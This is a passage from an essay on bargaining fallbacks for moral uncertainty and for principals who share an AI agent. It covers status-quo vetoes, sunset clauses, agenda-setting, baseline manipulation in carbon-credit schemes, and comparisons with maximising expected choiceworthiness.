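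A similar scheme for industrialised countries had the same problem. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports on Russian plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and another potent gas, SF₆. At one plant, waste SF₆ rose from 2% of useful output before the scheme to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. Useful output didn't rise to match, so growth in production can't explain the extra waste. The article gives an estimate of 28 to 33 million extra credits, which would have been worth more than half a billion euros at 2008 prices.

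These factories weren't bargaining over a shared agent, and the sums involved were unusually large compared with the cost of producing waste. But they had the incentive that the rule for sabotage describes, because extra waste cost them very little and other people valued its destruction highly.

### Defences

One defence is to take the status quo from a date before anyone expected talks. If the parties use last year's arrangement, party 1 still counts as having its 6 units, the lawsuit has no effect, and the agreement stays at (7.5, 2.5). The date must already have passed when the parties learn of it, because announcing a future date gives them time to improve their positions before it arrives.

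Setting the fallback at an earlier date also has drawbacks. If party 1 had lost the two units through bad luck, it would still bargain as if it had them. And if the talks fail, the parties are left in the current state, (4, 1), so a party that can walk away will compare the offer with that. Fixing the date therefore works best when a court or the agent itself can impose the agreement or restore the earlier state.

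Another defence is to have somebody else estimate the baseline. Schneider proposes an ambitious benchmark for HFC-23 emissions. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant. If its baseline follows its own record, raising its waste from 2% to 3% gives it ten more tonnes to destroy. Those tonnes are worth $1.4 million at the price above and cost about $20,000 to burn. If the benchmark is 1% for every plant, the plant earns credits for ten tonnes whether its waste is 2% or 3%. It could still earn more by making more refrigerant, so the rules would also have to limit creditable output. Even then, EIA's account suggests that some plants would produce up to the limit.

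Good estimates need a well-informed and independent estimator. *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment*, a response to Schneider's paper, concludes that the CDM's existing safeguards failed to produce realistic baselines for these projects. In the scheme that covered Russia, host countries chose whether to request international supervision, and only 3% of the credits came from projects that had it, according to Scientific American.

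An estimator could also replace parties' reports of their preferences. The AI in Yudkowsky's extrapolation proposal would predict what people want instead of asking them, so lying would gain them nothing if the predictions were good. People who knew this might start acting out the preferences they wanted the AI to find. Keeping up an act for years is harder than filling in a false ballot, but the stakes might be high enough to justify it.

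For moral theories, we can stipulate honesty. Voting methods generally give voters some reason to misrepresent their preferences, but Newberry and Ord remark that a moral parliament could avoid this by stipulation, just as it stipulates that the delegates don't know how the decision will really be made. This seems reasonable, because a theory's ranking of the options follows from its content, and no delegate exists who could lie about it.

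Moral theories can't act on their own, but the person who holds them can change the status quo before the theories bargain. Someone who suspects that their moral parliament will tell them to give away their savings could first spend the money on a house. If the fallback is the status quo, the theories that favour giving would then have to bargain for the sale of the house. Subagents, if they exist, might also act before the talks. For example, the part of a person that wants to sleep could make sure the laptop stays at the office.

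Real principals can lie and can act before the talks, and stipulating that they won't does not prevent them from doing so. They need rules under which honesty is in their interest or somebody can check the facts.

| Fallback | Lie that can pay | Preparation that can pay | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | Claiming a favourite that others dread | Making a dreaded option possible, or choosing a fanatic as representative | Secret ballots that don't affect which compromises pass |
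| Separate shares | Threatening to spend one's share on something others dread | Seizing a larger share | Shares set by an earlier date |
| Inaction | Claiming to be content without a deal | Starting some harm that only the agent can stop | Comparison with a world in which nobody built the agent |
| Status quo | Claiming to be content with the current state | Making the other party's current position worse | A baseline from before anyone expected talks |

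## Does a status-quo fallback entrench the present?

The current state may be unjust or out of date even if nobody has tampered with it, and using it as the fallback could make it hard to change. There are three reasons to expect this. Every extra party adds a veto, parties that start ahead stay ahead in the agreement, and each agreement becomes the fallback for the next one.

### How quickly vetoes add up

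Suppose each party has a 10% chance of disliking a proposed change, independently of the others. With ten parties, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With fifty parties it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, even though about 45 of the fifty would accept a typical change.

Objections usually come in clusters, which makes unanimity more likely. If the fifty parties form five groups of ten and the members of each group always agree, the chance that nobody objects rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Replacing ten identical copies of a moral theory with ten slightly different versions can therefore raise the number of vetoes from one to ten, however little credence each version has. So the more carefully someone lists the theories they find plausible, the harder it becomes for them to leave the status quo.

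This arithmetic assumes that the parties consider one change at a time. Suppose fifty parties consider a package of twenty changes, each worth 1 to every party that likes it and −1 to every party that doesn't. If they considered the changes one by one, there would be only about a one in ten chance that any of them would pass. But a typical party likes eighteen of the changes and dislikes two, so the chance that all fifty gain from the package is more than 99.9%. The parties can avoid much of the problem by bargaining over many things at once. But a package wouldn't win over Gregg or Jeff, who object to any improvement in a heretic's life.

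### Whoever is ahead stays ahead

In the example of two parties sharing ten units of money, the status quo of (6, 1) led to an agreement at (7.5, 2.5). Party 1 is still ahead by 5 after the talks, because the parties split only the remaining three units equally. The gap matters less when there is more to gain. With 100 units to share, the parties would end up with 52.5 and 47.5.

Weight also affects only those three units, so even at a weight of 90%, party 2 gets 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 of the ten units. This is awkward for someone who has recently changed their mind about ethics. Their current way of life reflects what they used to believe, and a theory they now find 90% likely has to bargain from that starting point.

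*Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) tested how unequal fallbacks affect what people get. In groups of three, 240 students in Bilbao divided 100 tokens. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposed a division and the group voted on it. If the proposal failed, the talks had a one in three chance of ending, in which case each player received a fallback payment. Half the students played under unanimity and half under majority rule, where two votes were enough.

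The theory predicts that under unanimity each player will get their fallback plus an equal share of what remains, however likely the talks are to break down. With fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40, the players would get about 13, 33 and 53 tokens.

| Fallbacks | Voting rule | First proposals that passed | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 30% | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 |
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 78% | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
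| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 38% | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 79% | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |

Under unanimity, the player with the best fallback earned the most. Under majority rule, a proposer needed only one other vote and usually sought it from the player with the lower fallback, so the advantage disappeared. But majority rule also removed the protection a fallback is supposed to give. A player who would have received 60 tokens if the talks had failed earned only 28.5 on average.

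With unequal fallbacks, the groups earned about 84 of the 100 tokens under unanimity, compared with 95 under majority rule, because more proposals failed under unanimity. Self-interest doesn't explain all of these failures. When everyone's fallback was 20, a proposal of 40, 30 and 30 passed only 38% of the time, while an equal split passed 85% of the time. Players with a fallback of 0 or 20 who cast the only vote against a proposal lost tokens by doing so, on average.

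Moral theories have no pride and no need to haggle, so the failed proposals are weak evidence about moral uncertainty. They are better evidence about principals, who are people. We don't know whether one part of a person would turn down a good offer because another part got more. The advantage of a good fallback under unanimity, by contrast, follows from the formula, so it applies to any parties that use it.

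### Refusing a change that helps everyone

The fallbacks in the Bilbao experiment stayed the same whatever the players did. But if an agreement becomes the next fallback, a party may refuse a change it would like today.

Suppose two towns share a reservoir, and both have to agree to any change in how much water it releases. This year it is unusually full, and a rule that releases more water would be worth 1 to each town. Next year there is an even chance of a drought. In a drought, the rule would cost the upstream town 4 and be worth 1 to the downstream town, which would therefore block its repeal. In a normal year, the rule makes no difference to either town. The upstream town's expected gain from the rule is

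1 − ½ × 4 = −1

so it refuses, and both towns miss out on the benefit they could have had this year.

An expiry date, or sunset clause, solves this. If the rule lapses after a year unless both towns renew it, the upstream town can let it lapse in a drought. Each town then gains 1 this year and risks nothing, so both agree.

Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study parties that face this problem repeatedly. In each period, two parties choose between two policies, and the current one continues unless both vote to replace it. Outside events, such as a recession, shift both parties' preferences in the same direction, but one party always favours one of the policies more than the other does. In one of their calculations, the parties prefer different policies 34% of the time but vote for different policies 77% of the time.

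The difference comes from a vicious circle. Each party expects some future disagreement, so it votes to keep the fallback it would want then. These votes make disagreement more common, so the current policy lasts longer and each party has even more reason to defend the policy it wants.

This can happen even to parties that usually want the same thing. Suppose both usually favour higher public spending, but one is less keen on it. The fallback matters only when they disagree, and then the less keen party always wants lower spending. During a recession, it may therefore vote against an increase it would like, because it expects the other party to block a return to lower spending afterwards.

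The result holds only if preferences change, the parties care about the future, and at least two of them have a veto. Under simple majority rule in this model, the median voter alone decides every vote and so has no reason to protect a fallback. No party has a reason to protect the fallback if it is the same in every period whatever they agree. In the 2011 draft, the parties reach complete gridlock as they become very patient, if their preferences are far enough apart. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that under certain conditions, parties that are patient enough can reach complete gridlock however similar their preferences are.

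Two nations that share an AI system for decades could easily meet these conditions. Moral theories can avoid the problem by agreeing once on a plan that covers both droughts and full reservoirs, so they don't have to renegotiate every year from wherever the last deal left them. This works only for circumstances that the person can foresee. Subagents may find the problem harder to avoid, because an agreement that expires may be hard to enforce between them. The part of a person that wants to sleep might refuse a late night it would otherwise accept, because "just this once" could become a habit.

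### When a lasting agreement helps

Expiry also affects how much power a party has when it is its turn to make proposals, so it is less clearly better than the reservoir example suggests. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) models two parties that set spending on a public good in each of two years. Every year, a randomly chosen party makes a proposal and the other accepts or rejects it.

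Suppose the good is school places and the number of children is falling. Party A wants to spend 6 in the first year and 2 in the second, while party B wants to spend 8 and then 4. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and what it wants.

If spending lasts until both agree to change it, and they spend 7 in the first year, both will want to cut it in the second. Whichever party proposes the cut can then get its favourite level, because the other prefers that to staying at 7. With even odds of 2 or 4, each party's expected loss in the second year is 2, compared with 1 if they spent 3 for certain. They could avoid this risk by spending only 3 in the first year, but then schools would be short of places while there are still many children.

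The parties can do better by combining the two kinds of spending. They could agree on a lasting programme of 3 and a top-up of 4 that expires after the first year. In the second year, A would like to cut the 3 and B would like to raise it, so each vetoes the other's change and spending stays at 3, a compromise that suits both parties.

Bowen and colleagues prove that a combination of this kind is efficient when both parties want less of the good over time. It is also efficient when they want more, if they can make temporary cuts. Over more than two years, the parties need carefully chosen expiry dates. If nobody can predict how circumstances will change, the parties need a lasting rule that adjusts to the changes. Such rules existed in ancient Egypt, where the tax rate depended on how far the Nile had flooded that year.

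When preferences are stable, a lasting agreement can be better than one that expires. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014), in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, consider two parties that repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to themselves. A lasting programme leads to more spending on the public good than one that lapses every year. It also makes both parties better off in expectation if they are patient, power changes hands often and their preferences are not too far apart. The party in power may later lose it, and a lasting programme limits what its rival can then take.

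Patience therefore makes parties defend their fallbacks when preferences change, which can lead to gridlock, but when preferences are stable it makes them value a fallback that protects them while they are out of power. Moral theories get this benefit only if the person lets different theories take charge at different times.

There is little laboratory evidence on agreements with lasting effects. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey in which groups could invest in a durable public good or make payments to particular members. As the theory predicted, groups invested more in the public good when a proposal needed more votes, so requiring wider consent doesn't always lead to stagnation. But the experiment compared voting rules and didn't test whether people refuse a good change because they fear being stuck with it.

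### Oregon's school budgets

There is political evidence about what happens when the fallback is very low. In the late 1970s, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls to a fixed "reversion" level.

Suppose the deciding voter wants a school budget of $100 per household and dislikes a budget above that as much as one equally far below it. If rejecting the proposed budget means no money and closed schools, this voter will accept anything up to $200. If rejection means a budget of $90, the voter will accept at most $110. A school board that wants as much money as possible therefore benefits from a fallback that is terrible for the voter.

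Oregon's school districts held votes like this. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a study of votes between 1981 and 1986, found that large districts used low reversion budgets and implicit threats of school closures to get more spending than voters wanted. In 1987 the state introduced a "safety net", which set the reversion level at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, compares the periods before and after this change and finds that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to use the reversion level as a threat.

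This is better evidence than a comparison between different states, though other things may have changed in Oregon at the same time. It supports a status-quo fallback over one that drops to nothing. But a status-quo fallback can also preserve what earlier threats achieved. If a board had already pushed spending up to $130, that would become the new fallback, and the board would have no reason to propose less. Only inflation would reduce its real value, because the guarantee was in dollars.

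In Oregon, one side wrote the proposal and the other could only accept or reject it. The Nash solution gives no party that advantage, so the Oregon results don't apply directly to moral theories or subagents. A similar problem could still arise if whoever chooses the options to consider leaves out those that a particular theory ranks highly. The risk is more serious for principals if one of them drafts every update to the AI system they share.

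### Does blocking bad changes make up for it?

Defenders of the status quo can reply that vetoes also stop harmful changes. The strength of this reply depends on how many good changes the vetoes block for each bad one.

Suppose each of ten parties independently has a 10% chance of disliking a good change and a 50% chance of disliking a bad one. The table compares unanimity with supermajority rules, which require more than a simple majority.

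| Votes needed | Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 1% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 5% |
| 7 of 10 | 99% | 17% |

Raising the requirement from nine votes to ten blocks another 39% of the good changes and another 1% of the bad ones. If the parties consider as many good changes as bad ones, this is worthwhile only if a bad change does about 40 times as much harm as a good one does good. That may be true of an irreversible change to a very powerful AI system, but it is hard to believe about most other decisions.

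With fifty parties, unanimity looks even worse. It lets through 0.5% of the good changes, while a rule requiring 40 votes lets through 99% of them and only about one bad change in 80,000. However, these figures depend on the assumption that a random set of parties objects each time. If the same minority always objects, a supermajority rule could let the others take everything that minority has, which unanimity would prevent.

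Vetoes also make it harder to find out which changes are good. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, the economist Charles Manski points out that deferring to the status quo can prevent a society from learning the merits of innovations. He considers trying different policies on different people and adjusting the mix as evidence comes in. Parties that would veto a permanent change might accept a small trial.

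### Comparing the remedies

According to Dziuda and Loeper, supermajority rules increase disagreement in two ways when agreements last. The more votes are needed, the more parties have to consent, and the more strongly each defends its preferred fallback because it expects more disagreement.

Making a policy especially hard to repeal can also backfire. In one example, three voters choose between policies L and R. Under simple majority rule, L is in force 69% of the time. A rule intended to favour R requires two votes to adopt R and all three to return to L. If the voters thought only about the present, this rule would reduce L's share to 55%. But when they think ahead, L is in force 99.96% of the time, because they are afraid to adopt a policy that they may be unable to repeal.

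Removing everyone's veto creates a different risk. Suppose three voters have 4, 3 and 3 units of money, and an agenda setter, who makes all the proposals but has no vote, has none. Under majority rule, the setter can take all 4 units from the first voter by giving the other two a tiny amount each. It can then take everything from the third voter with the support of the first and second, and everything from the second with the support of the first and third. The setter now has nearly all ten units.

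*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves that three rounds are enough for the setter to get its favourite outcome, even when voters think ahead. This is because at every vote, a majority prefers the outcome that would follow from accepting the proposal to the one that would follow from rejecting it. When side payments are possible and there are enough rounds, the result holds for any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, even one that needs 49 votes out of 50. It requires one party to control the proposals and the talks to have a final round.

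Sharing out the right to make proposals doesn't necessarily help. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2002) studies majority voting when people take turns proposing and each accepted proposal becomes the new status quo. If enough people get a turn, the last proposer is effectively a dictator in many distribution problems, and everyone else can end up worse off than if the group had done nothing. Vetoes prevent this, which is a good reason to keep them even though they slow down change.

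Side payments let the parties keep their vetoes and still agree. In the reservoir example, suppose the upstream town can pay the downstream town to repeal the rule in a drought. Repeal saves the upstream town 4 and costs the downstream town 1, so if they split the gain equally, the price is 2.5. This isn't enough by itself, because the upstream town's expected gain from adopting the rule is still negative:

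1 − ½ × 2.5 = −0.25

But if the downstream town also pays 1.25 this year, each town can expect a gain of 1, the same as with the expiry date, though they have to make two payments. Moral theories would have to offer concessions on other decisions instead of money, and there may be nothing to offer a theory that cares about only one thing.

Expiry dates are simpler, but someone has to decide what happens when an agreement expires. In the reservoir example, the towns return to the old rule, which both can accept. If a hospital closed when the agreement to run it expired, whoever needed the hospital least could demand a great deal for renewing the agreement, much as Oregon's school boards did with the threat of closing schools. It is therefore safer to return to the previous arrangement than to have none. Even then, people can't plan as confidently around an arrangement that may end next year.

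Governments sometimes make expiry automatic. According to Dziuda and Loeper, 24 American states have laws that close certain public bodies on a set date unless the legislature renews them, and Britain's income tax lapses every year unless parliament votes for it again. Automatic expiry avoids an argument over whether to add an end date to each new agreement. Adding an end date to an old agreement is much harder under a status-quo fallback, because any party that benefits from the agreement can veto the change.

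## Can a fallback be fixed without arbitrary choices?

Before any fallback gives a result, someone has to decide which choices the parties will bargain over together, which options to include, and what counts as doing nothing or as the current state. Two nations can negotiate the answers and write them into a treaty, but a person torn between moral theories has to decide alone. If two equally reasonable answers lead to different actions, it is hard to see why the person should trust either answer.

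### One bargain or two

Jenny, who must kill one person or let two die and must also give away $1 million, can expect (0, 0) if she makes the two choices separately and (9, 9) if she makes them together. The utilities of her four combinations are sums of the following numbers:

| | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| Let two die | −0.5 | 9.5 |
| Reduce extinction risk | 9.5 | −0.5 |
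| Help the homeless | −9.5 | 0.5 |

The killing matters 19 times as much as the money under the common-sense theory, and the ratio is reversed under the utilitarian theory. Separate coin flips ignore these differences, whereas in a joint bargain each theory concedes the choice that matters less to it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In principle, the right model would cover every decision Jenny will face, but nobody could use it. Any practical method has to consider smaller sets of decisions, and since there is no privileged way to divide them, they think it should give much the same advice however we do so. Bargaining does not meet this requirement, but MEC does if the theories treat the two issues as separate, because it only adds up values. If the numbers above were on a common scale, letting two die would score 4.5 on average and killing one −4.5, and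 reducing extinction risk would beat helping the homeless by the same margin. Jenny would let two die and reduce extinction risk, whether she made the decisions together or a year apart.

Using inaction as the fallback seems to solve the problem in Jenny's case, because the theories reach the same answer whether they bargain over her two choices separately or together. Doing nothing means letting two people die, and suppose each theory ranks leaving the money unspent level with giving it to its less preferred cause. If the theories bargain over the choices separately, the common-sense theory vetoes the killing and a coin flip settles the donation, which gives (−0.5, 9.5). If they bargain over both together, the fallback is (−10, 9) and the Nash solution is again (−0.5, 9.5). But the answers match only because inaction already gives the common-sense theory what matters most to it, so the utilitarian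 theory can't offer it much.

With two grants to make, the problem returns. Suppose one theory gets 10 from having its way on the first grant and 1 on the second, while the other gets 1 and 10. Unspent money is worth nothing to either. With inaction as the fallback, each theory gets 5.5 if they bargain over the grants separately and 10 if they bargain over them jointly. A status-quo fallback gives the same results if the money is currently unspent, and so do the separate shares of Moral Marketplace Theory.

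Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a principled way to decide how much goes into one bargain. On their view, which they call decisionism, a person's options are the plans that person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide now on any of the four combinations, so she faces one decision and should let two die and fund the work on extinction risk. Hardly anyone can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of their life, except perhaps someone about to die, so decisionism rarely requires the impossible model. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what it takes to be able to decide on something.

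This is a better answer than Newberry and Ord's appeal to common sense, and it fits what the theories would choose, since both do better in the wider bargain. But it makes Jenny's choice about killing depend on when she hears about the money. If the letter comes a week after she flips the first coin, she may already have killed someone she would have spared had it come earlier. Two people with the same credences and the same choices ahead of them could also act differently because one is better at planning. The problem is smaller for principals who agree on an agent's whole policy at the start, as in Critch and Russell's model, because they make only one bargain.

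### An application that nobody would fund

The set of available options can matter as much as the number of decisions being negotiated. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah runs a grant programme and receives four applications. He is uncertain whether all sentient creatures count morally or only humans do, and we can suppose that he splits his credence evenly between the two views.

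| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

The migraine researchers propose to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals, one after another. Both theories prefer eradicating the disease to this proposal, so Abdullah should presumably choose among the other three options as if the migraine researchers had not applied.

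Under the anti-utopia fallback, where each theory gets the worst it could get from any option, adding the rat research changes Abdullah's choice. Without it, the fallback is (10, 0). Eradicating the disease gives gains of 5 and 9, with a product of 45, and the other two grants each leave one theory with no gain. The rat research lowers the fallback to (−50, 0). The cash transfers then have a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease, so Abdullah switches to cash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by looking for the worst results only on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat research.

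The lottery doesn't need this repair. The theories' favourites are leaflets and cash transfers, so an even draw between them is worth (15, 5) with or without the rat research. Eradicating the disease, at (15, 9), is better than the draw for the humans-only theory and equally good for the all-species theory. The Nash agreement is a 7/9 chance of eradicating the disease and a 2/9 chance of the leaflets, worth about (16.1, 7). Eradicating the disease for certain isn't the Nash agreement because the all-species theory would gain nothing over the draw, making the product of the gains zero.

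But a new favourite does move the lottery. Imagine that instead of the rat research, Abdullah receives a proposal for a drug trial that would harm a great many animals and is worth (−50, 11). The humans-only theory now prefers it to cash transfers, and the draw is worth

½ × (20, 0) + ½ × (−50, 11) = (−15, 5.5)

From that fallback, the Nash agreement is to fund the cash transfers, at (10, 10). The drug trial gets no money, yet including it as an option lowers the all-species theory's payoff by about 6 units. The repaired version of anti-utopia also fails here, because the trial is on the Pareto frontier. The table adds inaction, assuming that unspent money is worth 0 to both theories.

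| Applications | Anti-utopia (all options) | Lottery | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, leaflets, disease | Disease | Disease (7/9) or leaflets (2/9) | Disease |
| The same plus rat research | Cash | No change | Disease |
| The same plus drug trial | Cash | Cash | Disease |

The humans-only theory's new favourite might justify a small shift towards that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a suggestion by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that the most a player could hope for affects what it can reasonably aspire to. But the trial adds only 1 unit to the most the humans-only theory could get, and nearly all of the change comes from the 30 units that the other theory's fallback loses.

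Someone choosing a career has to draw up the list of options, whereas Abdullah receives his applications by post. Under the random-dictator lottery, including one extreme option that a theory narrowly prefers can change the result, even though the person would never take that option.

### A theory with two favourites

The lottery is undefined if one theory ranks several options joint first and another theory does not rank those options equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set this problem aside, but it is likely to be common, because many moral theories permit a wide range of acts and rank them equally. Suppose George can either buy a car or use the money to save a child's life. He has 10% credence in Singer's view, which requires him to donate, and 90% in a common-sense morality that ranks the two options equally. His chance of donating could then be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on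 how the tie is broken if common-sense morality is drawn.

One repair is to toss a coin between tied favourites, which makes the chance of donating 55%. Economists more often use random serial dictatorship, which draws all the parties in a random order. The first party narrows the options to its favourites, the second narrows those to its own favourites, and so on. If common-sense morality comes first, Singer's view breaks the tie, so George donates whichever view is drawn first, even if he has only 0.1% credence in Singer's view. The Nash formula can't correct either result, because common-sense morality has nothing to gain from a deal, so whether George may buy his car depends on the rule for breaking ties.

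Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) show in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that each repair has to give something up. Random serial dictatorship gives voters no reason to lie, but it can be inefficient. In their example with four voters and four options, it gives two of the options a 5/12 chance each and the other two a 1/12 chance each, although all four voters would prefer an even draw between the first two. They prove that with at least four voters and four options, no extension of random dictatorship that treats voters equally and options equally can always avoid both this inefficiency and rewards for lying. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) revisits a broader version of this result, which covers every lottery rule that treats voters and options equally.

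These theorems matter less for a fallback than for a voting method, because bargaining can remove the waste and a lottery used as a fallback loses its protection against lies anyway. But we still have to choose a repair, and the usual standards for judging lotteries don't determine which one.

### Which current state?

Inaction and the status quo don't depend on the list of applications or on ties. They depend on a date and a description. Say that Abdullah's programme paid for leaflets two years ago and cash transfers last year, and that this year's money is still in the bank. Here are three ways to describe the current state:

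| Current state | Fallback | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The money stays in the bank | (0, 0) | Disease eradication |
| Last year's grant continues | (10, 10) | Cash transfers |
| The grant from two years ago resumes, because last year's was a one-off | (20, 0) | Leaflets |

If either past grant is the fallback, that grant is the only option that leaves neither theory worse off, so how the status quo is described determines the outcome. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent stops now or that it never existed, and it doesn't specify what happens to the money. If Abdullah funds nobody, the money might stay in the bank or return to a donor who would spend it on a yacht, and the theories might value these outcomes differently.

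Sometimes the facts determine the fallback. If the programme's charter renews last year's grant whenever the trustees disagree, the trustees know what their fallback is, even if they dislike it. Moral theories have no charter, so the person has to choose the rule. Choosing one convention and keeping it for every decision wouldn't show that the convention was right, but it would at least stop the person from picking whichever description gives a convenient answer for the current decision.

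### Doing without a fallback

MEC needs no fallback, but it needs a common unit for comparing theories, which can be just as hard to choose. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives the example of total and average utilitarianism. If eight billion people each become one unit happier, total happiness rises by eight billion units and average happiness by one. If one unit of total happiness counted the same as one unit of average happiness, average utilitarianism would have almost no influence. Gustafsson finds any other exchange rate arbitrary too.

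A common response is to normalise the scales. One method sets each theory's best option at 1 and its worst at 0, and another gives the theories' values equal variance. But someone has to choose which options to include, and this choice causes some of the same problems as a fallback. With Abdullah's first three applications, the first method gives disease eradication an average of 0.7 and the other two applications 0.5 each. After the rat research application arrives, cash transfers lead by 0.93 to 0.91, so he makes the same switch as under anti-utopia. Normalising over only the Pareto frontier again fixes the problem, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider bargaining and normalisation roughly equal on this point.

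Normalised MEC also faces the problem of small worlds, as Kaczmarek and colleagues note. If Jenny normalises each choice separately, all her options tie at 0.5. If she normalises over the four combinations of options, the combination of letting two die and funding the work on extinction risk wins with 0.95.

One of Gustafsson's cases shows that this can do real damage. You have equal credence in two theories, and you know that a new paper will soon raise one of them to 60%, though you can't tell which. You will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a partisan option, worth 5 on the theory that the paper supports and 1 on the other. After normalisation, the partisan option scores 0.6 and the safe one 0.4, so you will take the partisan option whatever the paper argues. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will support it, and your plan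 is worth

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

The same is true of the second theory, so both agree that you should have planned to play safe and get 4. A fresh lottery between the theories after the paper appears does only slightly better, at 3.64.

Gustafsson also finds problems with normalising over a larger set of options. If the set contains every possible option, some theories have no best one. Under total utilitarianism, for example, there is always a possible option with more happiness. William MacAskill and colleagues suggest weighting possible options by how likely the person originally thought they were, but Gustafsson sees no reason why old expectations should govern what a person ought to do now. Normalising over all the plans available at some earlier moment would solve the new paper's case. But today's choice would then depend on options that are no longer available, and someone would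 have to choose which moment counts, just as with the status quo.

### What would decide between them

Both approaches therefore involve a choice that is hard to justify, unless the theories share a scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred MEC in their 2019 draft, but in the published version they find bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to it.

Besides small worlds, the draft's one other objection to bargaining concerns dividing money. If the theories value money in proportion to the amount, a weighted coin toss for the whole sum scores as high under Nash's formula as dividing it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be equally happy with the toss, so they don't think the formula captures what makes dividing attractive.

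They consider fanaticism the most plausible reason to prefer bargaining after all. Their example is Heiyau, who is almost certain that insects can't suffer. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive, more than a billion for every human, so even a one-in-a-million credence that they can suffer implies over a thousand sentient insects per human in expectation. She therefore devotes nearly all her time and money to helping insects, which she thinks is almost certainly worthless. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) traces this problem to the expected value theory on which MEC is modelled. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it isn't clear whether fanaticism is a mistake, or whether any reasonable theory can avoid it.

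How well bargaining resists fanaticism depends on the fallback. Give Heiyau 1% credence in the theory that favours insects and only two options, helping insects or helping people. The lottery then gives insects a 1% chance. Under inaction, they could get everything:

| | Common-sense theory (99%) | Insect theory (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Help people | 1 | 0 |
| Help insects | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 |

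Here the Nash solution is to help the insects for certain if, according to the common-sense theory, doing nothing is at least 99 units worse than helping insects. Doing nothing is then so bad on that theory that the choice of project barely matters by comparison. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can't say whether real cases meet this condition, partly because no fallback stands out as the right one.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think it matters more what kind of problem moral uncertainty is. MEC treats it like uncertainty about facts, where a gambler can count every outcome in dollars. They find it more natural to seek a good compromise than a good gamble, and they doubt that moral theories share a common unit like dollars. An absolutist theory sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, while some forms of utilitarianism only rank outcomes as better or worse. This example also counts against Nash's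 formula, which requires each theory to measure how much better one option is than another, and Kaczmarek and colleagues restrict their own account to theories that do. Among those theories, the main dispute is whether an exchange rate or a fallback is easier to defend. A person who can defend an exchange rate has little reason to bargain, because MEC would then avoid both Jenny's problem and the bad plan in Gustafsson's case, though not fanaticism.
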